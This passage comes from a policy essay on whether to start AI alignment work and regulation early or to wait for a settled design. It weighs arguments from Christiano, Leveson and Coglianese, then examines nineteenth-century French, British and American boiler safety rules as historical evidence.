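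Christiano also tried to put an upper bound on how much researchers lose by not knowing the design. Suppose the most likely design has a 25 percent chance of being the right one. A researcher who works only on that design will be right one time in four, so knowing the design in advance would have made the work at most four times as valuable on average. In general, the gain from knowing is at most one divided by the probability of the most likely design. Researchers would lose a factor of ten only if no design had more than a 10 percent chance. Ord's estimate of a tenth was compatible with this, since he also allowed for work on the wrong risk, work that others would have done anyway and better tools later.

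The limit is an average, and a researcher who guesses wrong may still achieve nothing. It also holds only if people can describe the candidate designs well enough to work on them. Christiano thought they could, because AI alignment proposals at the time depended only weakly on details such as the network's layout or training method. He said that having the finished system might let researchers work several times faster, but would not give them an approach if they had none.

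He also thought the bet was most likely to succeed if AI arrived early, which is when alignment work would matter most. Like Cotton-Barratt, he expected diminishing returns, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times more important if AI arrived within 15 years. An early arrival would also leave less time to discover new principles, so the AI would be more likely to be prosaic. LeCun rejects the premise, but even someone who thought him 80 percent likely to be right would have reason to fund some work in case he is wrong.

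### Aiming at the wrong machine

The main objection to this work is that researchers may spend years studying a machine that nobody builds. Many early writers on alignment described AI in terms of symbolic reasoning or older forms of machine learning, and then deep learning took over. A field can also acquire specialists and habits that suit the wrong design and are slow to change.

One reply is to hedge by working on several designs at once. If the designs are equally hard to make safe and work on one does not help with another, Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption implies that each should get a share of the effort equal to its probability. If researchers think three designs have chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent, they should split their time in the same proportions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that works on the theory of AI alignment, made such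 a hedge in 2016. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a new project for the case that future AI resembles present machine learning. But a small group that splits itself among many designs may finish nothing useful on any of them, and nobody can work on a design that nobody has imagined.

Another reply is to study problems that any capable system would share. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts five research problems by their source. Two come from having the wrong objective, as when a machine does its job but causes damage that its makers forgot to penalise. Makers can forget this with almost any design that pursues an objective. MIRI's research agenda for advanced machine learning (Taylor et al., 2016) adds the requirement that proposed solutions still work on systems far more capable than today's. A safeguard that depends on the system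 never discovering some fact fails this requirement, because a more capable system may discover it.

This reply holds better for problems than for remedies. Two very different machines can both cause damage that their makers forgot to penalise, but the method that corrects one may not work on the other. Learning from human feedback, for example, requires a system that people can retrain. An early researcher can therefore be fairly confident that a failure mode they find is real, but much less confident that their fix will work on later designs.

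Governments can hedge as well, by preparing to regulate before they decide what to require. In the 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should hire experts, protect whistleblowers and build the capacity to test models now, because such institutions take years to create. This applies Ord's idea of serial depth to the state, and it creates the kind of general-purpose resource that he thought least vulnerable to nearsightedness. Winter and Bullock also want developers to report information about their most advanced systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) likewise argues that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive. An official who waits for proof of harm before asking developers for information may never get it. But the official must still decide what to ask for, and a badly chosen list could produce years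 of reports about the wrong things.

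## The case for regulating the hazard first and the construction later

Some people propose regulating in two stages, because early rules can lock in the wrong design but waiting can allow damage to happen first. Lawmakers would decide early what must not happen and how to check that it doesn't. They would leave rules about materials, shapes and methods until makers know what works. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, trace the idea of requiring a result and leaving the method open back to the Code of Hammurabi, which required builders to make a house's walls solid and a ship tight.

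The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) applies the idea to AI. Stuart Russell and eight co-authors list behaviours that a law might forbid, such as an AI system copying itself on its own initiative or breaking into a computer. Neither prohibition depends on how engineers build the system, so both would still apply if another technology replaced language models. They think a good red line is well defined and measurable, covers something plainly unacceptable, and is the same everywhere. They concede that some of their candidates fall short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction, for example, is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends.

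Someone still has to turn such a prohibition into engineering requirements. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators to do this. They argue that legislatures struggle to do it quickly, and they don't want to leave it to industry because many of the choices are about values.

### Why the boiler safety devices failed

Leveson's *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992) makes a well-known historical argument for general standards, comparing exploding boilers with the computers that were starting to control aircraft, reactors and medical machines. Leveson published a revised version in 1994, and IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the paper for product-safety engineers in 2021.

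Engineers had two main safety devices for high-pressure boilers: a safety valve that let out steam when the pressure rose too high, and a lead plug that would, in theory, melt when the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing despite these devices. According to Leveson, one reason is that engineers did not understand the hazard. They had quickly learned how steam behaves in an engine's cylinder, but they knew little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. Nobody understood the dynamics of steam generation until well after the middle of the century.

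The engineers also wrongly assumed that owners and operators would be rational, conscientious and capable. Operators were poorly trained and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

Poor valve design and tampering call for different rules. A better theory of steam would have improved the valve, but it would not have stopped a fireman from holding the valve shut. Regulators can ban tampering without a theory of steam, as long as they know that people tamper. Leveson does not count the explosions from each cause, so we can't tell from her account how much such a ban would have achieved.

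### Rules that require a method

Leveson warns that standards requiring specific approaches "often lag behind" as a technology progresses. Manufacturers may then feel no duty to do more than the standard requires. People who stand to profit from a particular technique also sometimes dominate the drafting.

She criticises N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer uses the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where identical parts fail at random and two good ones can outvote a broken third. By 1992 most computerised systems in commercial aircraft used it, and government agencies had certified safety-critical systems on that basis. But separate programmers can make the same mistake, and several experiments cast doubt on the assumption that the versions fail independently.

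Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 runs. A majority will be wrong about three times in a million runs if the errors are independent, but once in 1,000 if all three versions share the same error. A standard that required three versions would have made a method mandatory before anyone had established its benefit.

Leveson wants standards to set general criteria for judging any method, and to ensure that the people who build dangerous systems are competent and take personal responsibility. She also wants engineers to define safety in terms of the hazard. If the hazard is fire, they can then use materials that don't burn or install sprinklers, whereas a standard that equates safety with protective devices leaves them only the sprinklers.

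Her demand for competent people is a process rule, so only part of the proposal concerns results. The criteria can also be too general to enforce. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of a regulator that can require a railway company either to keep the plants beside its track from becoming a fire hazard or to keep them at least three feet away. The first rule would suit any railway, but the inspector and the company could disagree about whether a particular bush is a hazard. The second is easy to check, but somebody had to choose the distance, and three feet may be too little in a dry summer.

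### Room for invention

Much of the research on performance rules comes from Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. He accepts that these rules leave room for new methods. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, he explains that a carmaker can meet an exhaust limit by adjusting the fuel mixture, making the car lighter or installing a pollution control device.

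American pipeline rules, as described in the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, fix the method of protection only where one remedy works almost everywhere. Engineers understand how the outside of a steel pipe corrodes, and a low-voltage electric current prevents it under a wide range of conditions, so the regulator requires that protection. Excess pressure can also split a pipe, but designers can prevent this in several ways, such as using thicker walls or a different steel, so the regulator supplies a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the designer choose. The danger from people digging near pipes varies from place to place, so operators must take part in a call-before-you-dig system and also write their own prevention programmes.

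If only one method can achieve the required result today, a performance rule offers no more choice than a rule that requires that method, as Coglianese (2019) points out in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*. The performance rule offers more choice once someone invents a second method, which is more likely while a technology is young.

For AI, a rule about results can also cover ways of causing harm that a rule about construction would miss. Coglianese and Crum consider a ban on using race as a variable. A model under that ban could still discriminate by using postcodes, which may correlate with race. A rule against discriminatory results would cover both, but it needs a measure of discrimination, and the World Economic Forum group concedes that countries disagree about what counts as discriminatory.

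Nobody seems to have shown that performance rules work better overall. While summarising a 2002 workshop of regulators and researchers, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched the literature and asked colleagues around the world, but found no systematic study comparing the effects of performance rules with those of other kinds. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still described the case for such rules as largely theoretical.

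### Passing the test without being safe

A performance rule's effectiveness depends on its test. In the 1990s, diesel truck engines made by American manufacturers had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how the makers programmed their engines to pass the test, then switch on the road to settings that saved fuel but polluted more. The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The makers denied installing illegal devices, and the case ended in a settlement.

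Volkswagen later did much the same with its diesel cars for nearly seven years. At worst, the cars emitted 40 times the legal limit or more on the road. Regulators found out only because a small non-profit had paid a university researcher to test two of the cars outside the laboratory.

Manufacturers can also pass a test honestly and still sell products that hurt people. American regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man. Air bags that passed the test protected many people, but they killed some children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) describes a similar mistake with medicine bottles. Manufacturers met a standard for child-resistant containers, but adults found the bottles so hard to open that many left the caps off, and children could reach the pills.

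### When nobody knows how the machine will fail

Regulators could correct these tests because somebody eventually knew what to add, such as a drive on a real road, a smaller dummy or an adult trying to open the bottle. They can't correct a test this way when the failure mode is unknown. The hydrostatic test for boilers, for example, uses cold water, so it can reveal a weak seam but can't reproduce what happens when the water runs low over a hot fire. An inspector who had never heard of low water would have no reason to think the test had missed anything.

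In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) conclude that performance standards are incomplete unless the regulator can specify every problem in advance. They imagine a restaurant that uses an AI model to take orders and then lets it answer customers' questions about allergies, where a wrong answer could kill. A test of how well the model takes orders would not cover its answers about allergies.

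Regulators can measure how often a failure happens without studying its causes if the failure is common, but not if it is rare. If a machine runs *n* times without failing, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a catastrophe happens less than once in a million runs therefore takes about three million runs without one, all under realistic conditions.

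Regulators usually have to rely on models to predict rare catastrophes, and Coglianese and colleagues report that no model can include every scenario. One participant in their workshop worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their own models too favourably. Counting smaller accidents may not help much either. The National Academies observe that offshore oil companies can reduce ordinary workplace injuries with little discernible effect on the risk of an explosion.

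Supporters of hazard-first rules can answer that the developer should bear the uncertainty. Russell has written that developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. His World Economic Forum group suggests that developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured and evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use, before release. The group would add safeguards in case the argument is wrong, such as an automatic shutdown when a monitor detects a violation.

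Under a strict version of this rule, a system stays off the market if nobody knows enough about how it might fail to make the case for it. That may be right for a machine that could kill millions. But such a rule would probably have banned high-pressure steam in 1820, since nobody could have explained why a boiler was safe. Regulators would also have to judge arguments written by people who want to sell the product, which brings back the worry about self-delusion.

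The hazard-first view is therefore more convincing about prohibitions than about checks. A legislature can forbid boiler explosions without knowing how boilers work, but it can't design a good test without some idea of why they explode. The view's other claim, that construction rules should come later, has better support. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead suggest that requiring a particular design may be preferable when the risk is high and an existing technology is known to work well. Regulators can know that a technology works well only after makers have used it for some time.

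### Where the three views part

People who would wait, people who would start now, and people who would regulate the hazard first disagree on five questions that evidence could help answer.

1. Does a rule need a settled design or only a known failure mode? A rule that reduced accidents while makers were still building rival designs would show that knowing the failure mode can be enough. It would count for waiting if rules aimed at a well-understood failure did little good until most makers had adopted the same layout.

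2. Can rules come before accidents and work? A rule that came first would support an early start if it left people safer than those in a similar place without one. If early rules mostly missed the failures that later killed people, and the useful ones all came after disasters, that would favour waiting.

3. Do early rules freeze the design? Leveson reports that critics blamed Britain's extensive regulation of high-voltage electricity for its slow adoption there, partly because the insulation rules were stricter than necessary and made installation expensive. British engineers in the 1890s answered that Americans had paid for their faster development with more accidents. Those who would wait need cases in which a rule kept out a better design without making people safer. Cases in which makers changed the design freely under an early rule would support starting now. If construction rules held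 designs back and performance rules did not, that would favour regulating the hazard first.

4. Does knowledge from one design carry over to the next? Leveson thinks it often does. When Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, computerised the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, its engineers kept the established safety principles of the older hardware systems and wrote only about 6,000 lines of simple code. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, replaced the usual hardware interlocks with software. Patients received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and the company eventually fitted hardware safety devices. These are two chosen examples, and a longer record might look different. If old precautions usually proved useless on new machines, or most of the harm came from failures that nobody had seen before, early work would be worth much less.

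5. Can people survive the first serious failures and learn from them? Leveson calls trial and error a slow way to gather knowledge, and she warns that in some computer-controlled systems "even a few accidents may be disastrous". Waiting is reasonable if serious failures stay local and engineers fix the causes before anything worse happens. A first failure that nobody could contain, with no smaller ones before it, would prove the other side right, but too late to help. People therefore have to judge this question from near misses and from how quickly engineers respond to them.

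## Can rules come before accidents? French and British boilers, 1817 to 1882

In 1823 France had only a few hundred steam engines, and its government imposed detailed safety rules on the high-pressure ones. Britain already had thousands of boilers, but Parliament passed no law on explosions of ordinary factory boilers until 1882, almost sixty years later. France had imported the technology from Britain, so both countries used much the same machines. The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz compares the results in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* explains why the British waited.

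### What France required

Louis XVIII's *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression*, signed on 29 October 1823, applied to engines that used steam at more than two atmospheres. An owner had to get a permit, declare the working pressure and stay within it. Nobody could sell a boiler until it had passed a hydrostatic test at five times its working pressure, with a government engineer watching.

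Each boiler needed two safety valves, each large enough to release the steam on its own. The stoker could reach one, but the other sat under a locked grille and the owner kept the key, so a stoker who wanted more power could not weigh it down. Each boiler also needed two discs of an alloy that softened at a fairly low temperature. Steam in a boiler gets hotter as its pressure rises, so a disc that gives way at the right temperature lets the steam out before the pressure climbs much further.

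In his *Seconde instruction relative à l'exécution de l'ordonnance royale du 29 octobre 1823* (1825), Becquey, the director-general of roads, bridges and mines, told his engineers how to apply the ordinance. The first disc had to soften at 10 degrees above the normal temperature of the steam and the second at 20 degrees above. According to Becquey's table, steam at 5 atmospheres is at 154°C, so the discs for such a boiler had to give way at 164°C and 174°C. The table gives pressures of about 6.5 atmospheres and a little over 8 atmospheres for those temperatures.

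After the test, the engineer had a copper plate from the Paris mint screwed to the boiler to show its permitted pressure. He had the screw heads filed flush and stamped a fleur-de-lis over each, which made it hard to swap the plate unnoticed.

Other clauses required the boiler room to have at least 27 times the volume of the boiler, and large windows in light frames that opened outwards. A wall a metre thick had to stand between the boiler and the neighbours, and nobody could live or work above the boiler. These construction rules concern the room, not the boiler itself, and would limit the damage from an explosion whatever its cause. The ordinance also had a process rule, under which engineers visited every boiler at least once a year and sought the removal of any that looked dangerous.

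### A formula for the plates

In 1828 the government added a rule for the thickness of the boiler's wall. Fressoz calls it the first equation he knows of that defined the legal shape of a technical object:

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the minimum thickness in millimetres, *d* the boiler's diameter in centimetres and *n* its working pressure in atmospheres. The formula subtracts 1 because the outside air pushes back with one atmosphere of pressure. The force tending to split a cylinder grows with both its diameter and the pressure inside, so the formula multiplies the two. The extra 3 millimetres allowed for wear, heat and the strain of bending the plate.

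A boiler 100 cm across at 5 atmospheres needed plates 0.018 × 100 × 4 + 3, or 10.2 mm, thick. At 8 atmospheres the same boiler would need 15.6 mm. But officials also limited plates to 14 mm, because the fire damaged thicker ones, so a boiler for 8 atmospheres could be no more than about 87 cm across.

None of the formula's terms refers to an engine. The boiler could drive a pump or a cotton mill, and that summer officials told makers of low-pressure steamboat boilers to use the same table. But the formula depended on the boiler being a cylinder with rounded ends, made of rolled iron or copper and pressed outwards by the steam.

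Some parts of a boiler did not meet that description. Many British boilers had a large tube running through the water with the fire inside it, so the steam pressed on the tube from outside and could crush it. In 1858 the Manchester engineer William Fairbairn put tubes of different sizes in a closed water bath and raised the pressure until they collapsed. According to a biography of Fairbairn on the website Electric Scotland, he found that long tubes were much weaker than short ones, and that stiff iron rings could make a long tube behave like several short ones. The French rule would have suited almost any engine, but its formula did not include length and did not account for this kind of failure.

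Officials also changed the pressure test in 1828. They had learned from more than four years of experience that testing at five times the working pressure could strain rolled iron or copper without breaking it, so a boiler might pass the test and come out weaker. They cut the test to three times the working pressure for those metals and kept five for cast iron. The early rule was mistaken, but France still had few boilers and could correct it easily.

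### Whose accidents came first

Fressoz writes that high-pressure engines had caused no accidents in France before the government regulated them. He appears to be the only source for this, and the official count he uses for later explosions starts in 1827, so an earlier explosion could have gone unnoticed.

Even if he is right, the French had other accidents to learn from. *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820* (Fressoz, 2014) describes Paris newspaper reports of a series of explosions in Britain and the United States. Seven explosions in Britain between 1815 and 1820 had reportedly killed 42 people. The Paris health council had proposed the softening discs in 1819, after an autoclave, an early pressure cooker, exploded. The idea of a valve beyond the worker's reach came from a British parliamentary committee of 1817, whose advice Britain did not follow.

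The ordinance is therefore good evidence that a country can regulate before its own first disaster, but much weaker evidence that anyone can regulate before the first disaster anywhere. In Collingridge's terms, France had the advantages of both the early and late stages of a technology, since it could still change its boilers cheaply and could read about the harm boilers had done elsewhere. Britain could not have copied this policy so easily, because by 1817 its government would have had to make owners alter thousands of boilers, or exempt the old ones and give their owners an unfair advantage.

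Safety was only one of the government's motives. In 1822 the interior minister had banned high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of any home, which in practice kept them out of cities. The health council, which favoured industry, refused to apply the ban. It argued that high pressure saved a great deal of coal, and that the ban threatened every steam engine because anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by loading the valve. The minister withdrew the ban and turned to the Academy of Sciences, where a group that included Laplace and Ampère recommended the locked valve and the discs.

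Fressoz concludes that the rule reduced the risk and made it legal. Factory owners who complied could keep dangerous machines in the middle of Paris despite their neighbours' objections. A certificate that the machine was sound also made it easier to blame the worker. French mining engineers blamed workers for about a third of explosions, while British insurers in the 1850s blamed them for one in ten.

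The government handled gas in the same way. The engineer Antoine Pauwels had built a gasometer, a tank for storing gas, in a wealthy district of Paris, and it was ten times the size of the largest in London. Members of the Academy modelled their precautions on his tank. The resulting rule of 1824 set no limit on size, so it permitted equally large tanks in every French city. An early rule can therefore lock in a bad arrangement that the first investors have already built.

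### The locked valve and the discs

A safety valve can stick to its seat, so the government's 1824 operating instructions told stokers to lift the lever from time to time to make sure it moved freely. They could not do this with a valve under a locked grille. The instructions urged the owner to check the locked valve every day, but the industrial society of Mulhouse, in Alsace, considered the arrangement dangerous and refused to apply the rules strictly.

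Enginemen objected that both the discs and the locked valve took control away from them. Fressoz reports no technical fault in the discs, but few owners seem to have been eager to fit them. In 1827 the mining engineer for the Haut-Rhin, the district around Mulhouse, found discs on only four of its twenty boilers. Breaches of the ordinance were so common that judges did not consider one enough to convict an owner after an explosion.

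According to an engine manual of 1830, most accidents came from poor maintenance, yet owners gained legal protection by complying with the rules on equipment. This is the problem of false assurance again, and the yearly visit did little to solve it because the engineers looked at a boiler only from the outside and mostly checked that the required devices were there.

The 1824 instructions, which owners had to post in their workshops, included some advice that required no device. They warned that if the water had fallen too low, pumping more in quickly would throw it against red-hot plates and could produce more steam than the boiler could hold. They also told owners never to order extra weights put on the valves. French officials thus knew of at least two important failure modes before they had much experience of high-pressure boilers. By the 1840s their engineers had settled on four standard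 explanations for an explosion: these two, faulty construction, and worn plates. They left only 4 of the 58 explosions between 1827 and 1848 unexplained. Some of their explanations were probably too convenient, since blaming the stoker spared an engineer from asking why he had missed a worn plate.

### Britain leaves it to the owners

The House of Commons committee of 1817 recommended inspecting the boilers of passenger steamships. Britain had no official engineers to do the work, according to Bartrip, and nothing came of the recommendation. Steamships and railways got safety laws by the early 1850s, but factory boilers did not. Their owners told Parliament that inspection would violate private property and that any fixed rule would soon be obsolete. They also argued that they had every reason to prevent explosions, which destroyed their capital.

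Explosions became much more frequent all the same. A parliamentary committee later collected these figures, which Bartrip reprints:

| Decade | Recorded explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 |
| 1810–19 | 12 | 52 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 |

The rise from 2 explosions to 483 exaggerates the growth in danger. The early figures are almost certainly far too low, recording improved, and Britain used far more steam by the end of the period. But Bartrip finds that between about 1840 and 1869 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines, so the greater use of steam does not explain the whole increase. Men put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers with four storeys of people working above them.

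Until the 1880s, the only official inquiry into such an explosion was a coroner's inquest, held only if somebody had died. Jurors seldom understood boilers and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. Fairbairn, who often gave expert evidence, complained that people took this verdict as permission to go on being careless.

Fairbairn thought that regular examination could prevent most explosions. In January 1855 he and a group of manufacturers formally established an association in Manchester to inspect its members' boilers. It had 271 members, who each paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year per boiler. The inspectors could only advise. Fairbairn wanted to save lives, but he was open about also wanting to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

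The association stayed small. At first it paid nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up, while from 1859 insurance companies offered both inspection and compensation. Its committee believed insurance would make owners careless, but the association had to introduce its own guarantee in 1864. Ten years later it had only 2,689 boilers under regular inspection.

Private inspectors also had no power to shut boilers down. The National Boiler Insurance Company could refuse to renew the policy on an unsafe boiler, but its chairman knew of owners who had kept running theirs anyway, sometimes with disastrous results. Many clients would not stop work long enough for an inspector to look inside the boiler.

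In 1869 three members of Parliament introduced a bill for compulsory inspection. Henry Hiller of the same insurance company wrote to the president of the Board of Trade that the code this required would "most severely interfere with progressive improvements in the construction and working of boilers". He proposed that the government instead recommend private inspection and hold owners who neglected it liable for injuries. Both proposals would have brought his company customers. Another boiler insurer sent board members to London to lobby, and the bill's sponsors withdrew it in August without a debate.

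A member of the Manchester association's committee chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the question in 1870 and 1871. The parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety. It did recommend investigating every explosion, whether or not anyone had died.

Parliament adopted that idea in the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882, after several serious accidents, including one that killed 16 people in Batley, Yorkshire. Owners now had to report explosions to the Board of Trade, which could order an inquiry. The Act did not require boiler inspections or licences for operators, and no technical rules for land boilers followed until 1902. Britain thus started with a duty to report incidents, one of the rules that depend least on a machine's design. Nothing about the boilers of 1817 would have prevented Parliament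 from imposing that duty then, and recorded explosions killed more than 1,500 people between 1800 and 1869.

The Act could not have caused the fall in deaths that began around 1870. Bartrip lists several possible causes, including stronger steel plates, better riveting, private inspection and improved medical care, but does not claim to know how much each contributed.

### Did the French rule save lives?

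There seem to be no comparable accident rates for the two countries before the 1860s. Those decades matter most because France had a detailed rule and Britain had almost nothing. France had 58 explosions between 1827 and 1848, or between two and three a year. It had roughly 3,000 industrial steam engines in 1838, which gives a very rough rate of nine explosions a year for every 10,000 engines. That rate relies on the number of engines in a single year and counts engines instead of boilers. Nobody took a census of all British boilers, so there is no British rate to compare with it.

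For the 1860s, Fressoz finds similar rates in both countries, about six explosions a year per 10,000 boilers. For 1882 to 1892 his figures are 4.8 in France and 4.9 in Britain, although the French explosions killed about twice as many people per boiler.

On their face, these figures suggest that forty years of early regulation had achieved little, but the British rate depends on a guess about the number of boilers. Insurers estimated between 80,000 and 90,000 in the 1860s, while witnesses before the parliamentary committee estimated between 100,000 and 200,000. The witnesses' estimates would put the British rate between 2.4 and 4.8, which would make France look worse.

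Other considerations favour the French rule. French manufacturers adopted high-pressure steam sooner because their coal was expensive, so they may have kept more dangerous machines about as safe as the British ones. By the 1860s the government had handed so much of the inspection to industry that, in Fressoz's words, "the standard was no longer actually applied". Equal rates at that point do not show what effect the rule had while officials still enforced it.

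Fressoz thinks the rule guaranteed a minimum of safety but that British insurers did better work. Their inspectors visited up to five times a year, looked inside the boiler once a year, tracked corrosion and proposed repairs. About two in every 10,000 insured boilers exploded each year. If a fifth of British boilers were under inspection, which is Hiller's upper estimate for 1870, the average of six explosions per 10,000 implies a rate of about seven for the rest. An ordinary French boiler would then have been a little safer than an uninspected British one and much more dangerous than an inspected one.

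Inspection cannot explain all of that gap, because witnesses told the 1870 committee that the owners who paid for it were mostly people who looked after their boilers anyway. Still, French and British experts agreed that many boilers burst because they had worn out, which a rule about new boilers can only partly prevent. The French tried to deal with wear in advance by making the plates thick. Officials wanted a wall about nine times as strong as normal service required, and Fressoz puts the margin at ten. The British insurers dealt with wear by sending inspectors to examine the boilers.

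Fressoz sees a clearer benefit from the early French rules on gas. Around 1820, the Whitechapel gasworks in London stored gas in enormous sacks and another works used old beer barrels, while the first installations in Paris were far better built. London did not create a board to oversee its gasworks until 1872. This comparison covers the quality of the equipment but not the number of people hurt.

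### Did it hold back better boilers?

France provides a rough test of Hiller's prediction that a code would obstruct improvement. French industrialists complained of this in the 1860s. The thickness required by the formula did not depend on the quality of the metal, so a maker who bought better iron still had to use just as much of it. Fairbairn thought quality mattered more than thickness, and his association recommended a safety margin of five, half the French one by Fressoz's reckoning. Boilermakers began to replace wrought iron with stronger mild steel around 1865, which would have made the complaint more serious, but the French government abolished the thickness requirement in January of that year.

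The cost of the rule seems to have been modest. French boilermakers told an official inquiry in 1860 that their British competitors sold boilers for 30 to 40 percent less. The French makers blamed expensive coal and metal and the larger, better-equipped British workshops, and did not mention safety standards.

Fressoz goes further and argues that the rules probably encouraged invention. Before they could specify the discs, officials needed to know exactly how the temperature of steam rises with its pressure, and nobody had measured this at high pressures. So the Academy's physicists ran a glass tube 20 metres up a Paris tower and set out to measure it up to 24 atmospheres.

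The thickness rule may also have helped produce a new kind of boiler. Narrow vessels could have thinner walls, and after 1850 the French engineer Julien Belleville developed a boiler that heated water inside many small tubes. He advertised it as explosion-proof, and in the 1890s the Royal Navy chose it for its cruisers. Fressoz says only that the rule "seems to have played an important role". If it did, the French government unintentionally pushed makers towards a design that happened to be good. An equally strong push towards a bad design would have left less evidence, because the boilers it discouraged would never have been built.

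The French government rewrote its boiler rules about once every two decades for a century, and was still doing so long after the first makers had copied British engines. In its *Circulaire du 03/12/26 relative à l'application du décret du 2 avril 1926* (1926), the public works ministry explained that technical progress made it necessary to rewrite the rules from time to time. The ordinance of 1823 lasted 20 years, and its successors of 1843, 1865, 1880 and 1907 lasted 22, 15, 27 and 19 years. The government also amended some of them in between.

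By 1865 the softening discs required under the 1823 system were no longer compulsory, and owners had to fit only a second safety valve and a water-level indicator. The system's yearly visits by a mining engineer ended at the same time. In 1880 a decree again required a yearly inspection, inside and out, but didn't specify who should do it. From 1865 until 1926 French law had no rules on how to build a boiler.

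Construction rules then returned in a narrower form. For years the ministry had only warned against cast iron. The decree of 1926 banned it from most parts of a boiler, though the minister could exempt designs that offered special guarantees of safety. Makers otherwise remained free to choose their own materials and dimensions.

The pressure test outlasted the thickness formula, and boilers still had to pass it under the decrees of 1865, 1880 and 1907. It worked for boilers of iron or steel, with wide shells or narrow tubes. But the ministry warned in a 1926 circular that although a boiler had to pass the test to be safe, one that passed could still be dangerous.

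## Does a rule need a settled design or a known cause of failure? American boilers, 1816 to 1915

Historians have an estimated accident rate for steamboats on the western rivers of the United States for every year from 1825 to 1860, which they lack for the early French and British boilers. Congress passed two steamboat safety laws, in 1838 and 1852. The engine's basic layout had settled by about 1838 and stayed the same under the second law, so something other than a change in layout must explain any difference between the laws' results.

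### How a boiler failed at the dock

A western boiler was an iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with a fire at one end. Two wide iron tubes, called flues, carried hot gas through the water inside. The water kept the flues cool enough to stay strong as long as it covered them. When the boat stopped at a landing, its feed pump stopped too, and the water could fall until the tops of the flues were bare. The bare iron could get red-hot, and the steam around it could then crush it without any unusual rise in pressure.

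In March 1840, the Senate Committee on Commerce explained how this could happen even with enough water on board. Boats had three to ten boilers side by side, connected by pipes that let water flow between them. Passengers usually rushed to one side at a landing, the boat tilted, and water ran out of the higher boilers into the lower ones. The committee also had British figures on 23 explosions aboard steamers, 19 of which happened while the vessel was stopping or just as the engine started.

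The engineer might not notice that anything was wrong. He checked the water level by opening gauge cocks, taps set at different heights, but foam could throw the reading off by up to six inches. The steam gauge often showed normal or below-normal pressure just before an explosion.

### What the Franklin Institute tested

In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, steamboat owners refused to help the two men he sent. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute was studying the problem, and he agreed to pay for experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist in charge, put the cost at about $1,500.

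To test contemporary explanations for boiler explosions, Bache's team built a glass boiler 14 inches long and an iron one three feet long, both fitted with thermometers and gauges. The team proved that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, which ruled out the theory that this hydrogen exploded. Adding fresh water to a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further. This contradicted the theory that the fresh water flashed into high-pressure steam.

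Western boatmen also thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. The team fed steam into a boiler gradually, and it exploded anyway.

These findings mattered for choosing a rule. If hydrogen had caused the explosions, limiting steam pressure would have done little good. But if boilers burst because pressure rose slowly or because the iron was hot and weakened, then a strength test, a valve that nobody could overload and a steady supply of water would each prevent some explosions.

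Another group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how high temperatures affected iron, steel and copper. The researchers also found that steam pressure could squeeze some ingredients out of the softening alloys that French law required, making them less reliable. Bache suggested putting the alloy inside a metal tube, which would expose it to the heat but not the pressure.

The Institute sent its reports to the House in 1836 and 1837. It recommended inspecting and certifying boilers, setting minimum standards for safety devices, operation and engineers' qualifications, and penalizing people who broke the rules.

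Few of the people who ran boilers saw the findings, and Congress did not fully absorb them. The Senate committee's 1840 account still included the theory that spray flashed into steam when it rose into overheated vapour, four years after the Institute had reported the opposite. Some engineers did not want to read about the subject. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) retells a steamboat captain's account of the *Knoxville*, which exploded at New Orleans in December 1850. A boy had offered the boat's engineer a pamphlet about explosions that same day, and the engineer replied that he understood his business and had no use for such books.

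### A law without criteria

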